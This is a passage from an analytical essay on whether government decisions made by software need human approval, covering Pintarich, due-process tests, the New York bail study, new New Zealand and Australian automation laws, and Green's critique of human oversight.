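The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) supports this argument, though awkwardly. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. A tax officer typed details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that he did not read before it went out. According to the letter, the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, slightly more than the tax without the interest, and this "payout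 figure" included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake and would cancel only a very small part of the interest.

Two of the three judges agreed that Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but they still ruled against him. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. The letter looked like a decision, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

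The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought this might soon be "an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, a typist gets wrong and the officer signs without checking. The officer has still made a decision, even if it is not the one he intended. Kerr thought that letting an agency disown its letters by pointing to what its officer had been thinking would undermine basic principles of administrative law. The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted they would be, because human and automated decision-making now depend so much on each other.

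I think Kerr has the better of the argument about fairness.

Requiring a mental process is supposed to protect people from decisions that nobody made, but here it let the tax office avoid being bound by its own letter. The requirement is also easy to meet, because an official who deliberately accepts every recommendation has arguably reached a conclusion each time, however little thought went into it.

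A more basic weakness of the argument from legal authority is that a legislature can give the power to decide to someone else, or to a computer program. Kerr cited an Australian statute on business names that lets computer programs make decisions, and British and Australian social security law also allow this. The argument is therefore a reason for an agency to get permission before it automates, but not a reason for the legislature to refuse. Where the legislature has not given permission, the argument holds even if officials fail to catch errors, because an official who decides badly still has the power to decide.

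### Discretion

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that legislators cannot foresee every combination of circumstances and have not settled what they would want in cases they never imagined. Statutes often deal with this by leaving room for judgement. The Australian law on tax interest, for example, lets the Commissioner cancel a charge if "special circumstances" make it fair and reasonable, but does not list those circumstances.

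English courts have a related rule. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords held that an authority with discretion may adopt a general policy but must remain willing to listen to someone with something new to say. An authority that used a program to apply its policy to everyone, with no official able to depart from it, would seem to break this rule.

*The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion essay by the entrepreneur Reuben Steiger in The Contrarian, describes how Indiana's automated system cut off benefits to Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she missed an appointment to renew her eligibility while she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died. An official who knew where she was and had the power to excuse her absence could have kept her benefits going.

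But the case is weaker evidence for discretion than it appears. Hospital stays are common, so a programmer could have written an exception for them, and a strict official might have cut her off anyway. Discretion also allows officials to treat two people with the same facts differently, sometimes out of prejudice. And Hart's point is about rules, but software is no longer limited to the cases its designers foresaw. A language model can read a letter about an illness that no programmer anticipated and take it into account.

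An agency might therefore let software handle ordinary cases and send unusual ones to a person. This works only if the software can recognise an unusual case, which is difficult when the important fact is missing from the data. A caseworker may learn that fact from a phone call. But if she accepts the software's recommendation regardless, nobody is exercising discretion, and the argument for discretion gives no reason to pay for her approval. That argument depends on people catching mistakes, including bad results from rules the software applied correctly.

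### Due process, for a benefit cut and a parking fine

Due process is the American constitutional requirement that the government use fair procedures before it takes someone's life, liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York welfare recipients challenged a system that let officials stop their payments first and hold a full hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled for the recipients because someone who is wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while she waits. She must receive notice with reasons and be able to speak in person and question witnesses against her. The person who decides must be impartial and rely on the evidence from the hearing.

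Six years later the Court declined to extend this to disability benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that George Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before his payments stopped, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need and the decision relied largely on medical reports. The Court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure is due. Applied to human approval, they come out very differently for a means-tested benefit and a parking fine:

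| Factor | Cutting a means-tested benefit | Issuing a parking fine |
|---|---|---|
| The private interest at stake | Money for food and rent, which the household needs now | A small sum that the city can refund |
| The risk of error, and the probable value of another safeguard | Income and household records are often wrong or out of date, and an official may be able to correct them | The facts are usually simple, and a photograph may settle them |
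| The government's interest, including cost | Staff time, and payments it may never recover | Staff time for a very large number of small fines |

Some judges treat the test as a comparison of costs and benefits. In *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997), a federal appeals court took this approach to parking tickets and held that the officer who wrote a ticket did not have to attend the hearing. For human approval, the comparison is:

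reduction in the error rate × harm from an error > cost of the approval.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software wrongly cuts 10 per cent of the benefits it flags, that each wrongful cut does $2,000 of harm, and that an official's approval costs $30 and lowers the error rate to 6 per cent. The approval prevents 0.04 × $2,000 = $80 of harm per case, which is more than it costs. Now suppose that 5 per cent of parking fines are wrong, that each wrong fine does $70 of harm, and that approval costs $10. Even an official who caught every mistake would prevent only 0.05 × $70 = $3.50 of harm per fine, so it makes more sense to let drivers appeal.

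This argument depends heavily on the official catching errors. In the benefit example, she has to lower the error rate by at least 1.5 percentage points to justify the $30. If she catches nothing, her approval has no value under the test, and if she overrides correct recommendations, she makes things worse. The harm from an error also varies between people. A $70 fine that grows because a driver cannot pay it may do more damage than a short interruption to someone's benefits.

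*Goldberg* requires a hearing, but an official can sign a refusal without hearing from the person affected. The ruling therefore supports an early hearing more directly than it supports human approval, although approval helps people who would never ask for a hearing.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the *Mathews* test soon after the ruling for focusing on accuracy and neglecting other values, including dignity. If he is right, the government may owe a person a human decision even when it is no more accurate than an automated one.

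### Respect

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes the argument from dignity in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011). He argues that applying a law to a person is different from deciding what to do about a dilapidated house, because the person has a point of view that a legal procedure should take into account. On this view, a claimant should be able to explain herself to someone who understands what it is like to lose an income or care for a sick child.

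In a 1990 passage that Djeffal quotes, the European Commission similarly warned that people lose the capacity to influence decisions if institutions judge them solely by their "data shadow", the record their data leave behind. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) makes the related complaint that research on human oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks it should also examine whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the judgement.

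The Contrarian gives the example of Robert Austin, who was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter in late 2022 when Texas wrongly refused them food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid. Whenever he called to ask why, he could not reach anyone who could explain the decision or take responsibility for it. The refusal did the most harm, but it was also wrong to leave him with no one who could answer for the decision, and that would have been true even if he had not qualified.

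The argument that human approval shows respect for the person affected holds even if officials are not good at catching errors. A judge who listens carefully to a defendant before convicting him has treated him with respect, but only if she could have reached a different verdict. Likewise, an official can offer this kind of respect only with real power to depart from the software's recommendation.

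Officials approve most decisions without the claimant present, which is a difficulty for supporters of human approval. The claimant may never speak to the official or even learn their name. Contact with officials can also be humiliating, and some claimants would probably prefer a quick, correct answer from a computer to an interview with a suspicious caseworker. Respect is therefore a good reason to give people access to an official who can change the decision, but it only weakly supports having an official sign every file.

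### Accountability

The fifth argument is that human approval guards against what Thyraud called a "flight from responsibility". A claimant, a court or a manager can ask an official to explain her decision, but when software makes the decision, the agency can blame the supplier, the supplier can blame the data, and nobody has to defend the result. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) argues that human intervention is essential to prevent organisations from abdicating their responsibilities. It adds that human intervention is "not a panacea" and needs a better place in the wider system of regulation.

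An official can be answerable for a decision even if she failed to notice that it was wrong. That is when people most want someone to answer for it. Knowing she may have to explain a refusal may also make her more careful, but the argument does not depend on this.

However, the official who signs is often a junior employee who did not choose the software, set the threshold or decide how many cases she would handle each day. Holding her responsible can shield the people who made those decisions. The law can also hold senior people responsible without requiring anyone to approve each case, as Australian social security law does with the department head. The royal commission on Robodebt questioned ministers and senior officials about debts that software had raised.

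An official who has read the file can explain why a particular claimant lost her benefit, which a department head usually cannot do. Requiring the official's approval therefore adds some accountability if they record their own reasons. If they can only report that the system's score was high, a tribunal would learn as much from the system's logs.

Pintarich's case shows that even naming an official may not be enough to ensure accountability. Celantano told the court what he had been thinking, which helped the tax office avoid what the letter had promised. Kerr would have held the office to the letter whatever Celantano had meant. For someone who has borrowed money relying on a government letter, holding the office to it is a more useful form of accountability than an official's signature.

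## The case for letting the system decide alone

People who would let software decide alone usually compare it with the officials a government actually employs. *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), by the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, argues that critics hold automated systems to a standard that busy, tired and sometimes prejudiced officials do not meet either.

On this view, software gives two claimants with the same recorded facts the same answer, whichever office they apply to. It can answer at once, which matters to someone waiting for rent money. It can store the data and the rule behind each result, whereas an official may not remember months later why she refused a claim. An agency can also test software before anyone depends on it. For instance, it can run thousands of made-up claims through the software, then run them again with only the claimant's sex changed, which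 would be much harder to do with a caseworker.

These advantages are greatest for software that applies written rules. A model trained on past cases may treat identical files the same way but produce results that no one can explain in plain terms, and a language model can give different answers to the same question.

### How much officials disagree

Some of the best-known evidence on inconsistent officials comes from American asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared immigration judges in the same court who heard cases from applicants of the same nationality. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 88 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 5 per cent. Across the country, female judges granted asylum 44 per cent more often than male judges. Courts assigned most cases more or less at random, so differences between the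 applicants are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

An applicant's safety should not depend on which judge she gets. But we cannot tell from the study which judge was right, and a government could make its decisions consistent by applying the 5 per cent judge's standard to everyone. Many asylum cases also depend on whether the applicant is telling the truth, which software cannot look up. To find out whether software would decide better, and not just more consistently, researchers need cases where it later becomes clear whether the decision was right.

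### The New York bail study

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and economists, studied bail hearings, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court, so the decision was largely a prediction. Court records show whether each released defendant came back.

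*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) used about 758,000 bail cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. A model trained on some of these cases predicted failure to appear from the charge, the defendant's age and the criminal record, but not race. The study then simulated a policy in which the model ranked other defendants by risk and the court jailed the riskiest. The policy would have cut failures to appear by 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jailed 41.9 per cent fewer people with the same number of failures to appear. Some versions of the policy also reduced racial disparities while still improving on the judges' results.

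The judges made mistakes in clear cases as well as close ones. They released almost half of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear. Some of their mistakes came from inconsistency. The researchers built a second model that only imitated the judges, and it did better than they did. This model kept the judges' general habits but dropped their variation from case to case, so at least some of that variation was making decisions worse.

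The study's main difficulty is that nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The model would release some of these defendants, so the researchers had to estimate their behavior from that of released defendants with similar records. This could make the model look better than it is. If a judge jailed someone because of something she noticed in the courtroom that wasn't in the data, that person may have been riskier than his record indicated.

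The researchers partly got round this by using the differences between judges:

1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, since the court records show what they did.
2. Have the model jail the riskiest of them until the release rate matches that of a stricter group of judges.
3. Compare the failures to appear under the model with those under the stricter judges, who had similar caseloads because of the near-random assignment.

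The model also did better in this comparison, where it could only add to the people lenient judges had jailed, so there was no need to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the comparison does not test what would happen if the model freed people whom even lenient judges had jailed. The estimate that courts could jail 41.9 per cent fewer people is therefore less certain than the finding that the judges often jailed the wrong people.

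The gains are also only simulated, on the assumption that the court follows the model every time. In practice, officials who can override a score often do. Judges may also have had aims that the data did not record, such as keeping a parent with her children. Even so, this is good evidence that software can beat experienced officials at a prediction with serious consequences.

### Rules for software, discretion for people

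Many supporters of automation would not let software decide bail. They take the more moderate view that software should make decisions that follow from fixed rules, and people should make those that involve discretion. This leaves bail to judges, so the bail study does little to support this view. The case for automating rule-bound decisions rests on speed and consistency, because decisions such as whether someone has turned 67 require little prediction.

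Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act puts this view into law. It allows full automation only where another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

German lawyers distinguish these two kinds of freedom. An authority has discretion (*Ermessen*) when the law lets it choose how to act on settled facts, typically by providing that it "may" act. It has a margin of judgement (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) when it, rather than a court, makes the final decision on whether a vague term applies. For example, a court will not re-mark an essay that examiners have graded. Not every vague term gives the authority this margin, because courts usually decide for themselves what such terms mean. Section 35a therefore does not exclude software from all decisions that require interpretation.

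Under Section 24 of the same Act, if a person states facts that matter to her case and that the automated procedure would miss, the authority must take them into account. Tax offices do this by providing a free-text field on the return. If a taxpayer writes an explanation there, an official looks at the case. Tax offices must also select enough returns at random for officials to check, which can reveal errors that nobody has complained about.

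The well-known German model is less strict for most welfare benefits, where mistakes can do the most harm. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code permits a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions.

Other countries mark particular decisions as suitable for automation. An Australian statute (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), for example, does this for allocating provider numbers to health professionals who apply online. Few people would object to that. The arguments start when a legislature authorises automation more broadly, as New Zealand and Australia did in 2026.

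### New Zealand's benefits law

New Zealand's government uses the moderate view to defend its new law. In *Improving welfare system efficiency* (New Zealand Government, 2026), social development minister Louise Upston argues that the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward, and that unnecessary manual work delays them. She expects automation to reduce errors and give case managers more time with clients. She promises that MSD will use it only for straightforward decisions that "do not require discretion". MSD has ruled out generative AI such as ChatGPT, according to *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (1News, 2026).

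The power is broader than the limit Upston describes. MSD may approve an automated system "to make any decision, exercise any power" or take related action under "any specified provision". The Green Party (2026), which opposed the bill, described this as automation of "any and all decisions on benefits". That is an overstatement if the list of specified provisions leaves some decisions out. But the words that grant the power do not exclude discretionary decisions, so the limit depends on the safeguards and on MSD keeping to its plans.

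The Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) sets out those plans:

- In yearly reviews, software continues a benefit at the same rate if the client confirms that MSD's information is correct, and suspends it if she does not reply in time.
- In medical reviews, software processes certain medical certificates if the client reports no changes, and again suspends the benefit if she does not reply.
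- When a child turns 18, software removes the child from the caregiver's benefit, unless the caregiver has shown that the child is still in education and not financially independent.

Staff deal with clients who report a change. MSD normally gives at least 20 working days' notice, and it cancels most suspended benefits after eight weeks without a reply. Software can therefore stop someone's income without an official reviewing the case, whereas DWP's system for Universal Credit advances can only delay a payment until a caseworker reviews it.

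These decisions involve little discretion, but that is partly because the government changed the law. MSD explains that discretionary powers in the old Act prevented it from automating some processes. The new Act requires MSD to remove an 18-year-old from the benefit unless the caregiver proves otherwise. A legislature can make almost any decision meet the moderate test by removing the discretion before automating it. An official applying the new rule by hand would have little more room to help than the software does.

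MSD expects the wider package, which includes a 2025 law on yearly reviews, to save NZ$158 million over five years after costs. Within the 2026 bill, it expects only the rule on 18-year-olds to save money, about NZ$20.5 million. This saving presumably comes mostly from paying less in benefits, so it is not evidence that automation makes the work cheaper.

The Act also strengthens the safeguards. MSD must now consult the Human Rights Commissioner as well as the Privacy Commissioner on its standard for automated decisions. The standard requires substantial human involvement in any process where MSD cannot remove or sufficiently reduce unintended bias. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported these changes but remained concerned about the general power to automate. In its statement, MSD answers "no" when asked whether the bill creates or amends a decision-making power that could significantly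 affect people's rights or interests, although it warns elsewhere in the statement that people's payments could stop. MSD may mean that the power to stop payments already existed and that the bill only changes how it can use that power.

Parliament debated the bill under urgency, so it had no select committee stage or public consultation, as Crimp explains in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*. It passed on 29 May 2026. The New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) page dates royal assent to 4 June. Work and Income told clients in *Modernising our processes* that more automation would be possible from 1 July.

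### Australia's disability law

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds care, equipment and other support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. A 2026 amendment expressly lets computer programs make "evaluative determinations" about them. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that someone meets a requirement. The Act treats whatever the program does as done by the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme. This avoids the problem in Pintarich's case, where the mental process was missing.

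The procedure has four steps:

1. The chief executive arranges in writing for a program to act under a provision that the Act lists or the minister adds.
2. She issues a standard operating procedure, which is a decision tree. It lists circumstances that a program can identify objectively and gives an outcome for each, matching how she would decide.
3. The program applies the tree. If circumstance A, B, C or D is present, the answer is always yes. If E, F, G or H is present, it is always no.
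4. If the case fits none of these, a person decides it.

The department's example is a routine claim for cheap equipment. The program approves the claim if the item costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and fits the participant's existing plan. Otherwise, it sends the claim to a person.

The government argues this makes automation safe, consistent and transparent. Notices must state that a computer program took the action, and people keep their existing rights of review. The chief executive can replace a result that is not "correct or preferable". According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, she must also publish details of certain arrangements online at least seven days in advance.

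Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), three researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, made the most detailed criticism in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*. They write that they know of no earlier Australian law that explicitly authorised automated discretion. They contrast an imaginary benefit for everyone whom a database lists as a citizen, which software can check at least as well as a clerk, with one for citizens at risk of poverty, where someone has to judge that risk.

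The department replies that the program never judges anything subjective. This describes the program fairly, because the chief executive made the judgement in advance, when she wrote the tree. But she made it without knowing the people it would affect, and discretion exists so that an official can respond to those people. Section 35a would very likely prohibit the arrangement, because a statute that gives an authority a choice still gives it that choice after the authority has decided how it will always choose.

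Brennan and colleagues also object that only the chief executive can replace a result, and they expect long delays. Staff who notice a mistake cannot replace the result themselves, and she does not have to consider every request. The critics' fear that she could not review decisions the law treats as her own seems less serious, because the Act expressly permits it. They also pointed out that every example in the original memorandum was a rejection. The revised version includes an approval, the equipment example, but the Act still allows a tree to produce refusals.

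Human involvement elsewhere in the scheme may not help much. Under plans the government announced in 2025, trained assessors would interview participants using a questionnaire tool called I-CAN. The assessors could not change the budget it generated and could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. The agency said this was "not an automated system" because people would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues disagree because the assessors would have no real power over the result. Australia's existing aged-care tool works in a similar way.

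People with Disability Australia proposed a complete ban on automated decisions in *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), but Parliament did not agree. None of the Senate changes in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) concerned automation. The bill passed on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, and received royal assent the next day. In *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), current at 1 October, People with Disability Australia advised participants that most changes would not happen straight away.

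### When the rule is wrong

Consistency is good only if the rule is good. An official who misreads a rule harms the people whose cases she handles, but software that makes the same mistake harms everyone the rule covers. The Australian department itself calls incorrect rules applied "at scale" one of the central risks of automation.

Software can be more accurate on average and still cause this kind of harm. Statisticians often measure accuracy by the average squared error, which has two parts:

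average squared error = bias² + spread².

Bias is how far the results are off on average, and spread is how much they vary around that average. Suppose officials calculate a weekly benefit correctly on average but with a spread of $20, so their average squared error is 0² + 20² = 400. Software that always pays $15 too little has an average squared error of 15² + 0² = 225. The software is more accurate by this measure, but it underpays every claimant every week. A claimant may well get the right amount if a second official reviews her case, but running the software again would repeat the error.

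Supporters reply that a faulty rule is easier to find and repair than hundreds of separate human mistakes. An agency can correct the software once, search its records for everyone affected and pay them back. This is a good reply if the agency checks its rules and keeps usable records, but governments do not always do either. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments. Parliament had changed the law to give officials discretion over these cancellations, but the software was not updated and went on making them automatically.

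New Zealand's 2025 law on yearly reviews led to two failures within months. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reports that thousands of pensioners missed a winter energy payment because the law had included that payment by mistake. The Ministry of Social Development (MSD) also wrongly suspended benefits because so many people sent in their details on paper that staff could not process them in time. MSD apologised and repaid those affected by the suspensions, but it could not say how many there were because the information was in individual client files.

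People disagree about how far automation was to blame. The Greens treated the suspensions as a failure of automated decision-making. But the Public Service Association, the union that represents public servants, describes the 2025 law as "processed by real people" in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), and warns that automation will make such mistakes larger. The union has jobs to protect, but the details support part of its argument. The drafting mistake would have misled a conscientious official too. The suspensions show a different danger, that a deadline keeps running while replies wait for someone to read them. Automating suspensions without hiring enough people to read the replies makes that worse.

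### When the rule leaves something out

A rule that is right for most people can also be wrong for a particular person. Brennan and colleagues argue that simple automated systems "flatten individual characteristics", which matters especially in a disability scheme because participants' needs vary widely and can be hard to categorize.

The Australian procedure sends a case to a person if it matches nothing on the list. A case that matches something on the list but has another important feature is harder to handle. Suppose a decision tree refuses an expensive wheelchair cushion whenever a cheaper one is on the approved list. A participant has already tried the cheaper one, and it gave her pressure sores. Her case matches the rule for refusal, so the program refuses it without sending it to a person. Germany's section 24 would require the authority to consider the sores if she mentioned them.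 In Australia she might have to ask for a review and manage without the cushion until the review ended.

Keeping the decision with an official does not help a participant if the official has to follow the same rule as the system. Falck, in *The NDIS Transformation from Discretion to Rules*, argues that changes to the scheme in 2024 had already replaced much of its discretion with binding rules, and that these legally prevent officials from considering participants' needs as a whole. But Falck also points out that precise rules give people something definite to challenge. A participant who knows which rule led to her refusal can argue that it conflicts with the Act, which is harder when an official has simply concluded that her request was not reasonable.

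## The case that human approval is a false safeguard

Some critics of human approval also oppose letting software decide alone. They think that officials are bad at catching the software's mistakes, and that requiring an official's signature itself does harm by helping governments adopt systems they would otherwise have to defend. The best-known version of this argument is in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, in which Green (2021) surveyed existing rules and proposed a replacement.

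### The policies Green surveyed

Green collected more than 40 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and sorted them by what they ask for:

- Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Some stress that officials keep their discretion, so the software may advise but an official has the final say.
- Some ask for "meaningful" human input. This usually means that the official understands the system, can override it and does not rely on it too heavily.

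A restriction on solely automated decisions gives little protection, because an agency can escape it by adding a person who does very little. It also does not cover risk scores in criminal courts, where a judge is always formally in charge. Officials with discretion can reject good recommendations as well as bad ones. A requirement for meaningful input at least describes what a useful overseer would do, but Green objects that lawmakers have not checked whether people can do it.

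### Why officials may be unable to do the job

The research he reviewed, including experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen, suggests they mostly can't. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) summarises the failures he catalogued. Officials rubber-stamp recommendations, show automation bias, or depart from the software's advice in prejudiced ways. They also lose the skill to judge cases themselves once software does most of the judging.

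Human approval also conflicts with the usual reason for buying prediction software, which is that the agency expects it to predict better than its staff. The agency then asks the same staff to spot the bad predictions. If a caseworker could reliably tell which fraud scores were wrong, the agency would have less need for the scores.

This difficulty is less serious when the official can get relevant information that the software lacks, such as why a claimant missed her appointment.

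*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) analyses such arrangements with computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a procedure can and cannot work out. It separates setups in which a person only monitors the software, acts once at the end, or exchanges information with it throughout. Human approval often means acting once at the end. The software turns a claimant's file, x, into a summary and recommendation, f(x), and the official responds to that:

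decision = h(f(x)),

where h stands for the official's judgement. Suppose two claimants have different files but the software produces the same summary for both. The official then has no basis for treating them differently, even if one was in hospital and the other simply forgot. Working harder will not help her unless she can open the file or phone the claimant. Many failures of human oversight are outside the overseer's control in this way, as *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* points out.

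Lack of time also limits human review. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green telling the Financial Times that reviewers of banned Gmail accounts "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the EU's provision on automation bias for focusing on providers, although the bias also comes from the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A welfare office, not its software provider, decides how many claims each caseworker handles.

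### How approval protects a weak system

Green also argues that these policies make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge had consulted COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of re-offending, before sentencing Eric Loomis to prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the software's developer kept its method secret.

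The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and it required a written warning about the tool's limitations. It described COMPAS as "merely one tool available to a court". The court therefore excused the secrecy partly because judges were free to ignore the score, although it had no evidence that judges who read the warning would use the score more wisely. A later experiment, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found that such warnings had limited effects.

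In the court's defence, the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. If so, the score did Loomis no harm, but it is also hard to see what purpose it served.

Human approval can also shift blame from the software to the people using it when something goes wrong. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition software matched his photograph to a shoplifter. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The investigation was sloppy, but blaming it also let the department keep the software.

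The claim about blame is easier to support than the claim about adoption. Showing that oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad systems would require comparing governments that have these rules with similar ones that don't, and Green relies on individual cases instead. A cash-strapped agency might well buy the software even without such rules. Still, officials do cite human oversight to defend automated systems, as DWP did when it promised that staff would always decide under its new review model.

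### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Their reputation suffers instead of the technology's.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. The operators had handled the controls, but the plant's managers had tolerated a recurring blockage for weeks rather than shut down the reactor,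 and the designers had left out the water-level gauge.

Elish found the same pattern in the case of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the woman, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the backup driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided Uber was not criminally liable. The driver, who had apparently been looking down at a screen, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

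Unlike ordinary scapegoating, a crumple zone can form without anyone wanting to shift the blame, because of how people define a working system. Regulators treat an aircraft's autopilot as functioning correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the plane then crashes, the pilot is the only part that can have failed. An agency could reason in the same way that a wrongful refusal of benefits was the official's mistake, because the software only made a recommendation and the official had a button to reject it.

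The crumple-zone idea fits some government decisions better than others. Elish expects crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. She contrasts such accidents with those involving the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Wrongful benefit decisions also usually emerge slowly, and in the Robodebt affair the inquiry criticised ministers and senior officials. A child-protection worker who closes a case on the software's advice a week before the child dies is much more likely to be blamed. Elish also writes about public opinion, mostly in the United States, not legal liability.

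Some lawyers also want to change the liability rules. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability for AI products from the person in the loop to the people outside it who made the important choices. In a government office, those people would include the managers who bought the software and set its threshold.

### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

Whether human approval works depends on what the official is meant to do, which lawmakers seldom specify. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, and one official may have several at once.

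| Role | What the person is for | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing factual errors, adapting the result to unusual circumstances, countering bias | A caseworker sees that the software has counted someone else's wages |
| Resilience | Limiting the damage when the system breaks down | A manager stops all suspensions after a data feed fails |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for the decision | An official writes the refusal letter herself |
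| Dignitary | Treating the affected person with respect | A claimant explains her situation to someone who can act on it |
| Accountability | Carrying legal or moral responsibility | A named official appears before the tribunal |
| Stand-in | Showing that someone has done something about the risk | A minister mentions the official in Parliament |
| Friction | Slowing the system down | Staff can approve only so many suspensions in a day |
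| "Warm body" | Preserving human jobs | A union agreement keeps caseworkers at the approval step |
| Interface | Helping people use the system | A clerk enters a claimant's answers and reads out the result |

Crootof and colleagues object to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, though they take no side on whether decisions need a person. The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into the trap when they add a human to make up for software's inflexibility and expect the combination to have the strengths of both. It can just as easily have the weaknesses of both, if a slow official delays the easy cases and the software's pace leaves the official no time for the hard ones.

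An arrangement that helps caseworkers in one role can hinder them in another. DWP's practice of hiding the risk score from caseworkers should help them correct errors, but it stops them from explaining to a claimant why the model selected her.

The list weakens Green's argument a little. He mostly tests oversight by whether people correct the software, and an official who does that badly might still slow down a mass suspension or explain a refusal. But a government that wants approval for those reasons should say so rather than tell the public that the official is there to catch mistakes.

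### Institutional oversight instead

Green would make institutional oversight the main safeguard. This means controlling the system as a whole, through testing, audit and authorisation, instead of relying on someone to check each case. His proposal has two stages:

1. The agency justifies the system. It must show that an algorithm is appropriate for this decision at all. If it plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it must also produce empirical evidence that they can do so effectively.
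2. The public and its representatives review the justification. The agency may adopt the system only if they approve it.

A city that wanted to use a fraud score for housing benefit would have to explain why a prediction about similar people should affect how it treats an individual claimant. It would then have to give its own caseworkers realistic files, some with wrong scores, and measure how many of the wrong scores they caught at their normal pace. If they caught few, the city could not count their approval as a safeguard, and would have to justify the software without that approval or abandon the software.

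This reverses the burden of proof. At present, an agency can usually assume that its officials are effective until a scandal shows otherwise. Canada's directive on automated decisions only partly changes this. It requires a department's most senior civil servant or a cabinet committee to authorise the riskier systems, but it does not seem to require proof that the deciding officials notice errors. Oakland and Seattle come closer to the public stage, because their city councils must approve new surveillance technology.

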